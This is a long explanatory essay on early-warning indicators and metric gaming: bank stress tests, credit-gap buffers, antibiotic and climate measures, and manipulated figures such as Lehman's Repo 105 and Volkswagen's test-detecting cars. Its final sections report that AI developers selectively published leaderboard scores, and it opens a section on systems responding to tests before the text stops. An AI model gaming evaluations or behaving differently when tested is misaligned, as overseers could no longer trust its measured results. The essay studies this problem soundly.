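Investors who distrusted the July test's verdicts could still use its data. The authority had published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each government's bonds, so analysts could apply their own loss estimates.

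### Higher losses and a smaller fall in 2026

All 32 banks in the June 2026 US test stayed above their minimum capital requirements. In the scenario, unemployment reached 10%, house prices fell 30%, commercial property prices fell 39% and share prices fell 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected more than $708 billion of losses, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property.

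Yet the banks' aggregate capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to 11.2%, before recovering to 12.7%. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. The ratio fell by 2.8 points in the 2024 test and 1.8 in 2025.

The reason was higher projected interest income, which more than offset higher projected loan losses. The Federal Reserve's full results (2026) attribute the higher losses to growth in loan balances of around 10% in 2025 and to harsher conditions in parts of the scenario. Projected income rose because the Fed's models assume that a bank with strong recent income will also earn more in a recession, and because the scenario left long-term interest rates higher than the year before. As with the invented bank, higher revenue improved the result without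 the loans becoming any safer.

The comparison with 2025 is also imperfect because only 22 banks took that year's test. Smaller banks in the group generally take part every other year, according to the Federal Reserve's background to the test (2026). The 32 banks' combined capital ratio had in fact fallen from 13.2% to 12.8% during 2025.

The Levy Economics Institute objects that the test counts the income from high interest rates but not all the losses they cause. When rates rise, older bonds and fixed-rate loans lose value, but part of the loss stays out of the capital ratio until the bank sells them. Such losses helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In the Fed's scenario, rates fall as unemployment rises, which raises the value of those bonds and loans. If inflation kept rates high during a recession, banks could lose money on loans while having to sell bonds at a loss.

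This is a serious gap in the scenario. The Fed has tested recessions with rising interest rates in exploratory exercises, but those did not affect banks' buffers. But the gap does not show that large banks are short of capital. Their aggregate ratio stayed 6.7 percentage points above the 4.5% minimum, so the missing losses would have to be very large to use up that margin. An individual bank could still be much weaker than the aggregate.

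The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer because the Fed's board had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that take public comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks had sued for more say in how the Fed designs the test. In September the board voted 6–1 to invite comments on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026).

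From 2028 the Fed will also set each buffer from the average of a bank's two latest results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements, 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese account of the decision. Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the changes, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

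Averaging two years of stress test results delays both increases and decreases in a bank's capital requirement. If a bank's projected fall in capital rose from 1.6 percentage points one year to 3.6 the next, the average would be 2.6, and the remaining point would be added to its requirement a year later. Because projected falls have been shrinking, averaging would make requirements slightly stricter now. The Levy Economics Institute is concerned that it would delay the rise in requirements when projected falls start growing again.

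### What tests of separate banks leave out

A stress test can only show what would happen in the chosen scenario. Supervisors can use several scenarios, but they have to think of a danger before they can test for it. In 2011, European supervisors were reluctant to include a danger that investors already feared.

Even with the right scenario, testing each bank separately misses some of the ways banks harm one another. The Fed assumes each bank's balance sheet stays the same size, but in a crisis banks often sell assets to raise cash or improve their capital ratios. These *fire sales* push down the price of those assets for everyone who holds them.

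Suppose ten banks each own $30 billion of similar corporate bonds, and each sells $5 billion. If one bank's sale lowers the price by 1%, that bank loses $0.25 billion on the $25 billion it keeps. If all ten sell and the effects add up, the price falls by 10% and each bank loses $2.5 billion. Testing each bank separately would show a $0.25 billion loss that the bank could absorb, but would miss most of the $25 billion that the ten banks lose together.

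Contagion can also spread through unpaid debts. If one bank fails, its lenders take losses, and some of them may fail too. The US test partly accounts for this by making the banks with the largest trading businesses assume that their biggest trading partner defaults. In a 2024 exploratory exercise, the Fed also had the largest banks assume that five large hedge funds failed at once. Neither calculation includes the losses that could then spread from these banks to other firms.

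### Asking a whole market what it would do

The Bank of England has tried to trace these interactions across a market. It had seen their danger in September 2022, when prices of British government bonds, or gilts, fell sharply. Pension funds that had borrowed against gilts had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further until the Bank began buying gilts.

In 2023 the Bank launched its *system-wide exploratory scenario* with about 50 participants, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. It gave them all the same severe ten-day market shock and asked what they would sell, how much cash they would need and who would lend it to them. It then checked whether their answers were compatible and ran a second round that took account of the first.

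Several funds said they expected to borrow more from banks against their bonds, but the banks said they would be unwilling to provide the extra loans. If the Bank had questioned only the funds, their plans would have looked sound.

According to the final results, published in November 2024, the gilt market held up, partly because pension funds had built larger reserves of cash and other liquid assets since 2022. The sterling corporate bond market looked weaker, because many firms planned to sell and few planned to buy.

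Participants described what they expected to do, and they might behave differently with real money at stake. The exercise covered a single scenario and set no capital requirements. But it gave the Bank evidence about firms that bank stress tests don't include. In December 2025 the Bank began a second exercise, on private equity and private credit.

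## Do measures of causes warn earlier than measures of harm?

A stress test estimates what a bad scenario would cost, but not how soon one is likely to happen. To decide when banks should build up extra capital, regulators need an indicator that changes well before the harm. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) compares several candidates. Banks' losses on loans, the most direct measure of harm, performed badly. Losses stay low throughout a boom, so regulators can't use them to tell a mild boom from a dangerous one. The best indicator measured a cause of the harm, namely how far the ratio of private debt to GDP had risen above its long-term trend.

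### Scoring a warning

A warning has to come early enough for people to act on it. Banks may get up to a year to raise capital, so the Basel Committee wanted a signal at least two to three years before a crisis. A signal ten years early is not much better than none, because precautions cost money and officials lose support for them if nothing happens.

Researchers also count how many crises an indicator catches and how many false alarms it gives. Suppose they have 200 yearly readings from many countries, 20 from the two years before a banking crisis and 180 from normal times. The table shows the results for three warning thresholds.

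| Threshold | Pre-crisis readings above it | Normal readings above it | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 18 of 108 (17%) |
| 6 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 14 of 59 (24%) |
| 10 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |

A lower threshold catches more crises but gives more false alarms. To compare indicators without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the second column against the third for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis reading is higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the table's three points to each other and to the corners of the plot gives an AUC of about 0.78.

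The AUC does not depend on how rare crises are. Even at the highest threshold in the table, fewer than a third of the warnings are correct, because normal readings outnumber pre-crisis ones nine to one.

### From a credit gap to a capital buffer

The *credit-to-GDP ratio* is the total debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP. It includes loans from every kind of lender, because banks can suffer from a credit boom that other lenders financed. The ratio tends to rise over decades as financial systems develop, so economists subtract its trend to get the *credit-to-GDP gap*.

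The Basel Committee calculates the trend with a standard tool called the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which finds the line that minimises this sum:

Σ (ratio − trend)² + λ × Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

The first part grows when the trend is far from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. A larger λ (lambda) therefore gives a straighter line. Economists who study ordinary business cycles use a λ of 1,600 for quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and λ increases with the fourth power of cycle length, so the Committee uses 1,600 × 4⁴, or roughly 400,000. The filter is "one-sided", meaning the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

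The gap then gives a guide for the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up in a boom and can use in a crisis. The guide is zero for gaps of up to 2 percentage points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25% of risk-weighted assets (2.5% × 4 ÷ 8), so a bank with $500 billion of these assets would need another $6.25 billion of capital. National authorities can set a buffer different from the guide's if they explain why.

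The Committee's figures for the United Kingdom show how the guide would have worked before the crisis that began there in the third quarter of 2007.

| Quarter | Credit (% of GDP) | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
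| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap passed 2 points three years before the crisis but reached 10 points only one year before. If banks had been given a year's notice, the full buffer would have taken effect just as the crisis began.

In the United States, the gap averaged more than 7 points in each of the five years before the 2007 crisis. SRISK hardly moved late in the same boom. The gap, which measures debt, was much better at showing that danger had built up, although a warning that lasts five years is little help in predicting when the crisis will come.

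### How often the gap has been right

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, developed the gap and have done much of the research that supports it. Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, studied 38 crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. With a threshold of 4 points, the gap caught 79% of the crises at a one-year horizon and gave false alarms about 18% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate how well the gap gives early warning. Because the data were annual, Borio and Lowe also counted signals from the year of the crisis itself, some of which may have come too late to help.

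A threshold of 7% for one-year growth in credit, after inflation, caught 74% of the crises but gave false alarms about 40% of the time. The credit gap, which reflects debt accumulated over several years, was a better indicator. Also requiring share prices to be far above their trend cut false alarms to less than 5% but missed more crises.

The 2008 crisis provided a test on new data. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Drehmann (2009) added property prices to their earlier indicators and found that the extended set had been fairly successful at warning of trouble in several banking systems then in distress, including the US system.

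*Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2021), a later and larger study covering 41 economies and 27 crises, gives a less favourable result. The gap exceeded a 6-point threshold in 66% of the quarters in the three years before a crisis and in 29% of normal quarters. Its AUC was 0.77. If a country has a crisis every 25 years, about 12 of every 100 quarters fall in the three years before one. At those rates, 100 quarters would include about 8 correct warnings and 26 false ones, so only about one warning in four would be right.

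The gap missed some crises because they did not come from domestic borrowing. In the year before their banking crises, it averaged −11.2 points in Germany (2007) and −6.3 in Japan (2008), according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which attributes both crises to banks' international exposures. German households and companies had not borrowed unusually heavily, but German banks had bought American mortgage securities. The gap also gave a false alarm in Australia, where it averaged 17 points in 2007 and no banking crisis followed.

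More detailed data can help a little. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that household debt and cross-border debt can also help predict crises.

### Can officials trust the latest reading?

Officials have to act on the credit-to-GDP gap as they calculate it at the time, but later data can change it. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared US gaps calculated from the data up to each date with gaps calculated from all the data through 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They came mainly from changes in the estimated trend, because nobody can tell from the last few readings whether a rise is a temporary boom or a lasting change. Corrections to the underlying statistics contributed little.

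Suppose that in one quarter the ratio is 126 and the trend is 120, so the gap is 6 and the buffer guide is 1.25%. If debt keeps growing for several more years, the recalculated trend for that quarter may be 125. The gap would then shrink to 1, and the guide would drop to zero.

Edge and Meisenzahl found that high readings in 2001 and 2003 disappeared in this way. If regulators had responded by raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points, and banks had kept another point as a precaution, US banks would have been short $58.8 billion of capital in late 2001 and $67.3 billion in mid-2003. They cite an estimate that banks lend $1.86 less for each dollar of missing capital, which implies roughly $109 billion and $125 billion less lending, soon after a recession. If requirements had risen by half a point and banks had kept no extra capital as a precaution, the shortfalls would have been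 only $2.1 billion and $1.1 billion.

The BIS economists reply that the gap should be judged by how well it predicts crises, since that is what officials want to know, rather than by how closely it matches the revised gap. Drehmann and Yetman calculated each trend only from earlier quarters, so their AUC of 0.77 already reflects the error from estimating the trend without later data. By that standard, the 2003 reading is harder to dismiss, since it came four years before a severe banking crisis. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The Credit-to-GDP gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, accept that many of the criticisms are accurate. But they argue that critics have misread the gap's role, which is to give authorities a common reference point for their decisions.

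This reply is a better answer to the statistical objection than to the practical one. The gap predicts crises better than chance, but a regulator who raises capital requirements in the wrong year still discourages useful loans. Drehmann and Yetman estimate that anyone who followed the gap mechanically would get wrong signals in about three years out of ten.

Researchers also disagree about how to draw the trend. Kauko and Tölö (2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* and found that a much lower λ worked best. But *Measuring the Credit Gap* reports that a λ of 1,600, the usual business-cycle value, performs far worse than 400,000 on Drehmann and Yetman's test. A simpler calculation may do almost as well as any filter, since Lof and Jylhä (2019) show in *Mind the Basel Gap* that the gap nearly equals the change in the credit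 ratio over the previous four years.

The choice of formula probably matters less than this debate suggests. Drehmann and Yetman's best alternative to the Basel filter would be right in only one more quarter every ten years. All these methods detect roughly the same thing, which is debt growing faster than income for several years.

### When to release the buffer

The gap does not reliably show when a crisis has begun. In the United Kingdom it was still rising in early 2009, more than a year after the crisis began, partly because GDP was falling. A rule that tied the buffer mechanically to the gap would have made banks keep the full buffer when they most needed to use it.

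Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, examined more than 40 crises in 36 countries. The gap typically rose three or four years beforehand, but credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were better at showing that a crisis had started. Spreads also gave false alarms, reaching very high levels after the dot-com boom although no systemic banking crisis followed. The study concludes that no single indicator would work well both before a crisis and once one has started.

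Other indicators fall between these two. One is the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, which measures strain they already feel. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013) found that the credit-to-GDP gap performs best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones.

The Covid-19 crisis was the first downturn in which authorities widely released these buffers, according to Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020). The capital that banks had built up for a credit crisis was available, even though no measure of debt could have predicted the pandemic.

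### Antibiotic use as an early measure of resistance

The most obvious early indicator of antibiotic resistance is how many antibiotics people take. Health agencies measure this in *defined daily doses*, which count each drug in units of its standard adult dose. In 2005 Herman Goossens and colleagues compared 26 European countries in the *Lancet*. Outpatient use in 2002 ranged from 10.0 defined daily doses per 1,000 people per day in the Netherlands to 32.2 in France. Countries that used more antibiotics generally had more resistance.

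Comparing countries cannot show that heavy antibiotic use came before resistance. Countries that prescribe heavily may also have weaker infection control, and doctors who often see resistant infections may prescribe more or stronger drugs. Changes over time are better evidence. In 2024, the EU's agencies for disease control, food safety and medicines published their fourth joint analysis of antibiotic use and resistance in people and farm animals. It linked the use of carbapenems, quinolones and newer cephalosporins in people to *E. coli* that resisted the same drugs. It also found that resistance had fallen in countries that had cut antibiotic use.

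But resistance does not always fall when use does. At the start of the 1990s, British doctors wrote about 320,000 prescriptions a year for sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotics. By 1999, after official advice to restrict the drugs, they wrote about 7,000 a year. Virve Enne and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2001 that 39.7% of the *E. coli* they tested from patients at the Royal London Hospital were resistant to sulphonamides in 1991, and 46.0% in 1999. The increase is small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected fall.

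One likely reason is that bacteria often carry the genes for sulphonamide resistance on plasmids, small loops of DNA that they can pass to one another. The same plasmid may carry genes for resistance to other drugs. When doctors prescribe one of those drugs, bacteria with the plasmid survive and reproduce, keeping their sulphonamide resistance too. Sulphonamide-resistant bacteria can therefore stay common even after doctors have almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides.

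Finland had a better result with a different drug and bacterium. Use of macrolide antibiotics dropped from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992. Helena Seppälä and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997 that the share of group A streptococci resistant to erythromycin, a macrolide, then fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. Antibiotic use is therefore a reasonable warning that resistance may increase, but a fall in use is much weaker evidence that it will decline.

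### Four climate measures with different delays

Climate change has a clearer chain of causes. Emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide, the higher concentration raises temperatures, and higher temperatures cause damage. A change in emissions therefore affects measures of concentration first, then measures of temperature, and then measures of damage.

| Measure | When a change in emissions becomes visible | Main uncertainty |
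|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Within about a year | How much gas will stay in the air, and everything below |
| Concentration | After several years, because natural swings hide small changes | How much warming it will cause |
| Temperature | After a decade or more | Who will suffer, and how badly |
| Damage | After decades, or centuries for sea level | How much of the damage climate change caused |

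Temperature measurements can't show for many years whether emission cuts are working, because each year's emissions add little warming compared with natural variation. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.018°C. El Niño can change a single year's average temperature by 0.1°C or more.

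Waiting for damage is also risky because temperatures stay roughly level for centuries after emissions stop. Suppose governments regard the damage at 2°C of warming as unacceptable but start cutting emissions only when they see it. If they cut emissions steadily from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years, they will emit another 600 billion tonnes (40 × 30 ÷ 2), which adds 0.27°C. To stop at 2°C, they would have to start at about 1.73°C, before the damage reached the level they wanted to avoid. The sea would keep rising in either case, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets take centuries to adjust.

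### Why monitoring systems need both kinds of measure

Measures of causes usually change first, but their value depends on a link to harm that may be weak or change. German banks got into trouble without a domestic credit boom, and sulphonamide resistance persisted after prescriptions fell. Measures of harm don't depend on that link, but by the time they rise, patients have died, banks have failed or land has flooded. AI presents a similar choice, since tests of what systems can do give early but indirect evidence, while incident counts record harm that has already happened.

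The less a precaution costs, the less certain officials need to be before taking it. If one warning in four is right, a precaution is worth taking when it would save more than four times its cost in a real crisis. Drehmann and Yetman cite estimates that a systemic banking crisis typically costs a country 100% of its annual GDP or more. A capital buffer that prevented even a twentieth of that loss would be worth having if it cost less than 1.25% of GDP per warning. An equally uncertain warning would not justify an expensive or irreversible step.

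Several monitoring systems therefore use an early measure to start precautions and a later one to check or end them. Under the Basel guidance, regulators look at debt when deciding whether to build up the buffer, and at market stress and bank losses when deciding whether to release it. In 2023 EU governments agreed to cut human antibiotic use by 20% between 2019 and 2030, and also set targets for three resistant bloodstream infections. For climate change, the atmospheric record is a check on the emissions that countries report.

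Measuring both a cause and its harm can also show that the assumed link between them is wrong. In Britain in the 1990s, sulphonamide prescriptions fell to very low levels but resistance persisted, so prescription data alone would have made the policy against resistance look successful. When a cause declines and the harm does not, however, the reason may be delay. Officials can tell a delay from a mistaken assumption only if they have estimated beforehand how long the harm should take to respond. Atmospheric carbon dioxide can keep rising while emissions fall, as long as emissions exceed removals, so a rising curve does not show that emission cuts have failed. There was less reason to expect such a delay with sulphonamides, so after several years of very low use, persistent resistance was good evidence that prescribing less of the drug would not be enough.

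## How do reported numbers get manipulated, and what limits it?

An indicator that has predicted trouble well can stop predicting it once officials act on it, because the people it covers then have a reason to change the number. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". British officials had tried to control the money supply through its past relationship with interest rates, and the relationship had broken down. Most people know Goodhart's law in the broader wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

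In Goodhart's own version, a relationship between two quantities can fail without anyone cheating. The American psychologist Donald Campbell included cheating in 1976, when he argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. If a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers may corrupt the scores by altering pupils' answers, and may also distort the schooling by teaching little except what the test covers.

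People can change a reported number without changing the hazard in at least four ways. They can choose a flattering time to measure, leave out unwelcome results, avoid looking for problems, or adapt to the test.

### A smaller balance sheet on the reporting date

Lehman Brothers published its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, and before its failure in 2008 it used a type of repo to shrink the balance sheet it reported on those dates. In an ordinary repo, the borrower's accounts still list the bonds that secure the loan as an asset and add a debt for the cash borrowed. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash it received, and the accounting rules of the time then let it record the loan as a sale. The firm called these deals Repo 105.

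The table shows the effect for a hypothetical firm that raises $50 billion and uses the cash to repay other debts. It leaves out the extra 5%.

| Billions of dollars | Assets | Debt | Equity | Assets ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 350 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
| After an ordinary repo | 350 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
| After the same deal, recorded as a sale | 300 | 275 | 25 | 12 |

A few days into the next quarter, the firm borrows again and buys back the bonds, and its balance sheet again matches the first row. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008. Lehman published a net leverage ratio of 12.1, which would have been 13.9 without these deals. The deals cost more than ordinary repos, so Lehman had little reason to use them except to improve its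 published figures.

Banks can also lower a reported figure without misstating anything, by shrinking for the reporting date. The largest banks must hold extra capital based on a score of their importance, which regulators have calculated from year-end figures. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), Behn and colleagues found that these banks cut back a range of activities at year end, and that banks with more to gain from a lower score made larger cuts. In a Federal Reserve study, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that the largest US banks lowered their extra capital requirements mainly by reducing derivatives in the fourth quarter. Each score is a share of a worldwide total, so a bank that shrinks at year end also raises the scores of banks that don't.

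This temporary shrinking affects other firms too. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, found in daily data that non-U.S. banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large American repo market just before each quarter ended. The money market funds that normally lend to them had to place their cash elsewhere for a few days. Campbell's second concern applies here as well, because the reporting rule disturbs the market that regulators want to keep stable.

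### Unpublished trials and untested cattle

Selective reporting can mislead readers without any false figures. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared medical journals with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as the regulator had judged them, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and 22 were not published. A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 48 of 51 as positive, or 94%, while the regulator had judged 38 of all 74 positive, or 51%.

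The regulator at least had the missing trials on file, whereas no such file exists if nobody looks for a problem. After the first American case of mad cow disease, in December 2003, the Kansas meatpacker Creekstone Farms wanted to test all its cattle to win back Japanese customers. The US Department of Agriculture, which also promotes American beef, refused to let it buy the test kits, and a federal appeals court sided with the department in 2008.

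The department argued on scientific grounds that a negative result would reassure customers more than it should, because farmers send most cattle to slaughter too young for the test to detect an infection. In 2006, after a large survey had found very few cases, the department also cut its own testing to about 40,000 animals a year, or roughly 0.1% of those slaughtered. That may have been a sensible use of money, but a low count is less convincing when the body that benefits from it also decides how much testing anyone may do.

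### Passing a stress test with cheap insurance

Adapting to a test is harder to condemn, because a bank that becomes safer in order to pass has done what supervisors wanted. Adapting is a problem when the bank improves only its test result. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) gives an example from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

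A bank would have had to keep renewing the contracts to stay protected, and they would have become prohibitively expensive as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks did this without seeing the Fed's full models, which is relevant to the dispute over whether the Fed should publish them.

### Should the Fed publish its models?

Since 2020 the stress test has helped set each large bank's capital requirement. Until recently, the Fed described its models in general terms but kept the exact equations secret. *Testimony of Francisco Covas* (Covas, 2024) presented the banks' objections to Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group for large banks. One big American bank's stress capital buffer went from 5.6% of risk-weighted assets in 2020 to 2.5% in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and 4.8% in 2023. For a bank with $500 billion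 of these assets, the rise from 2.5% to 4.8% would require another $11.5 billion in capital. Banks have about three months to meet a new buffer, compared with two years for a change in the surcharge based on importance scores.

Covas argues that much of this movement had little to do with risk. The Fed's models assumed that a bank's expenses grow in proportion to its assets. When banks' deposits at the Fed grew during the pandemic, the models projected higher expenses, although such deposits cost almost nothing to hold. If banks can't predict their requirement, they keep extra capital in case it rises, and Covas says they lend less as a result. The expense model is the banks' best example because outside reviewers could find and correct that kind of mistake.

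The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other associations also argue in a letter that stress test results bind banks like any other regulation, so the law requires the Fed to publish the models and scenarios and invite comments. The institute and four other groups sued in December 2024, soon after the Fed announced that it would open up the test. The case is on hold while the Fed carries out its promises. In the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement of the proposals, vice chair Michelle Bowman said that the commitment was an effort to avoid litigation, and also that capital requirements should face public scrutiny.

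Under the October 2025 proposals, the Fed would publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its known limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered (staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). It would ask for comments before making any material change, defined as one that could move any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

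The scenarios would also become easier to predict. The Fed already had published guides for unemployment and house prices, and it proposed seven more. For example, the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) sets out a guide for mortgages, under which the gap between mortgage rates and ten-year Treasury yields would rise by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, to a peak of at least 3 points.

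### How a bank could use a published equation

Suppose a published model projects that two kinds of business loan would each lose 4% in a recession, but a bank estimates from its own records that one would lose 3% and the other 7%. The riskier loans pay more interest. If the bank moves $50 billion from the safer kind to the riskier kind, the model's projected loss on that money stays at $2 billion, while the bank's own estimate rises from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Other banks can read the same model, so they may all move into the same loans.

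Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the proposals, expects this kind of shift. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he also predicts that comments will push requirements down, because banks will object to models that overstate their losses and keep quiet about models that understate them. He warns that a long annual review will stop the Fed from updating its models quickly. This happened at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose regulator used a stress test with published rules before 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model of mortgage defaults while the test was in force, and that the test badly underestimated the two companies' losses.

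Barr calculates that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue models to offset most of this increase, so overall requirements would hardly change. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the new revenue models use the industry's own estimates, which banks have a reason to make more optimistic.

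The Bank Policy Institute has called worries about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* argued the opposite in 2016: the pressure to raise returns gives banks an irresistible reason to game the test, so the Fed should not have to prove that they do. The evidence for gaming under partial secrecy is fairly good. Besides the macro hedges, Covas cites a study by Bräuning and Fillat (2020), which found that tested banks' portfolios had grown more alike since 2011 because banks with poor results copied those with good ones. Covas presents this as a harm caused by opacity, but it also suggests that banks already respond to what they can infer about the models, and publishing the exact equations would make that easier.

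The complaint about volatility is a weak reason to publish the formula, because averaging two years of results, which the Fed is also introducing, smooths the requirement without disclosing it. The complaint about accountability is stronger, since a secret formula that imposes billions of dollars in costs can contain errors that outsiders can't see. Guynn reports in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing* that the academics Feldberg and Metrick favour publishing a test's outputs but not its inputs. Publishing only the outputs would preserve what investors valued in the 2009 test, but it wouldn't help anyone find a faulty coefficient.

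Barr proposes instead that the Fed stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. The Fed would set buffers by a public rule and raise them enough to replace the capital the test now requires. It would keep its models private, since their results would no longer determine any bank's requirement. Banks would then have less reason to distort those results, as Goodhart's law implies. Barr concedes that the buffers would match each bank's risks less closely. The Bank Policy Institute's head of capital advocacy told Banking Dive that the plan was poor policy and inconsistent with the law and the Fed's commitments.

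Barr lost the argument at the Fed. In February he dissented again from the decision to keep the existing buffers, which he called outdated (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*). On September 30, 2026, the board approved final rules close to the proposals. According to 鲍, banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. That makes it harder to prepare for a single shock. The Fed is still taking comments on a model of banks' non-interest income.

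The Fed can change its models but, as Barr pointed out, banks will still know the ones it has published. Researchers will be able to check whether loans whose risk the models understate grow faster than others.

### How air samples contradicted official reports

Outside measurement can expose a false report even when inspectors never visit the source. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once widely used in refrigeration and insulating foam. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, phased out its production by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006, so the only emissions should have been leaks from old foam and equipment.

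The amount of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Montzka and colleagues (2018), using measurements from NOAA's network, which includes Mauna Loa, found that changes in the winds and faster demolition of old buildings could each explain part of the slowdown. But concentrations in the northern hemisphere were also rising relative to the southern, which suggested new emissions there. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

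Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan and models of the winds to trace the source of the polluted air. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no station close enough. Studies published in 2021 found that both global and Chinese emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

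This worked because CFC-11 has no natural sources and stays in the air for decades. A factory can hide its production records but not the gas that escapes from its products. Munyan's daily market data similarly showed what happened at banks between their reporting dates.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to a problem that now affects AI. The company programmed about 11 million of them to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings had been accurate, but only for how the car ran during the test.

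### Choosing which AI results to publish

AI developers run many of the tests of their own systems and choose which results to release. Outside tests also leave them some choice. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compared answers from two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better one, and the resulting ranking became important for marketing. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many versions privately and reveal only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

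Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, with a true score of 1,300, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 will average around 1,320. A rival that tested only one equally good version would score 1,300 on average and appear to be behind.

The site's operators disputed several of the findings and argued that new votes after a release gradually correct a score inflated by luck. That is a good answer when people keep voting on the same version that the public receives. In April 2025, however, Meta's entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. It ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public was later ranked 32nd.

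### When the measured system responds to the test

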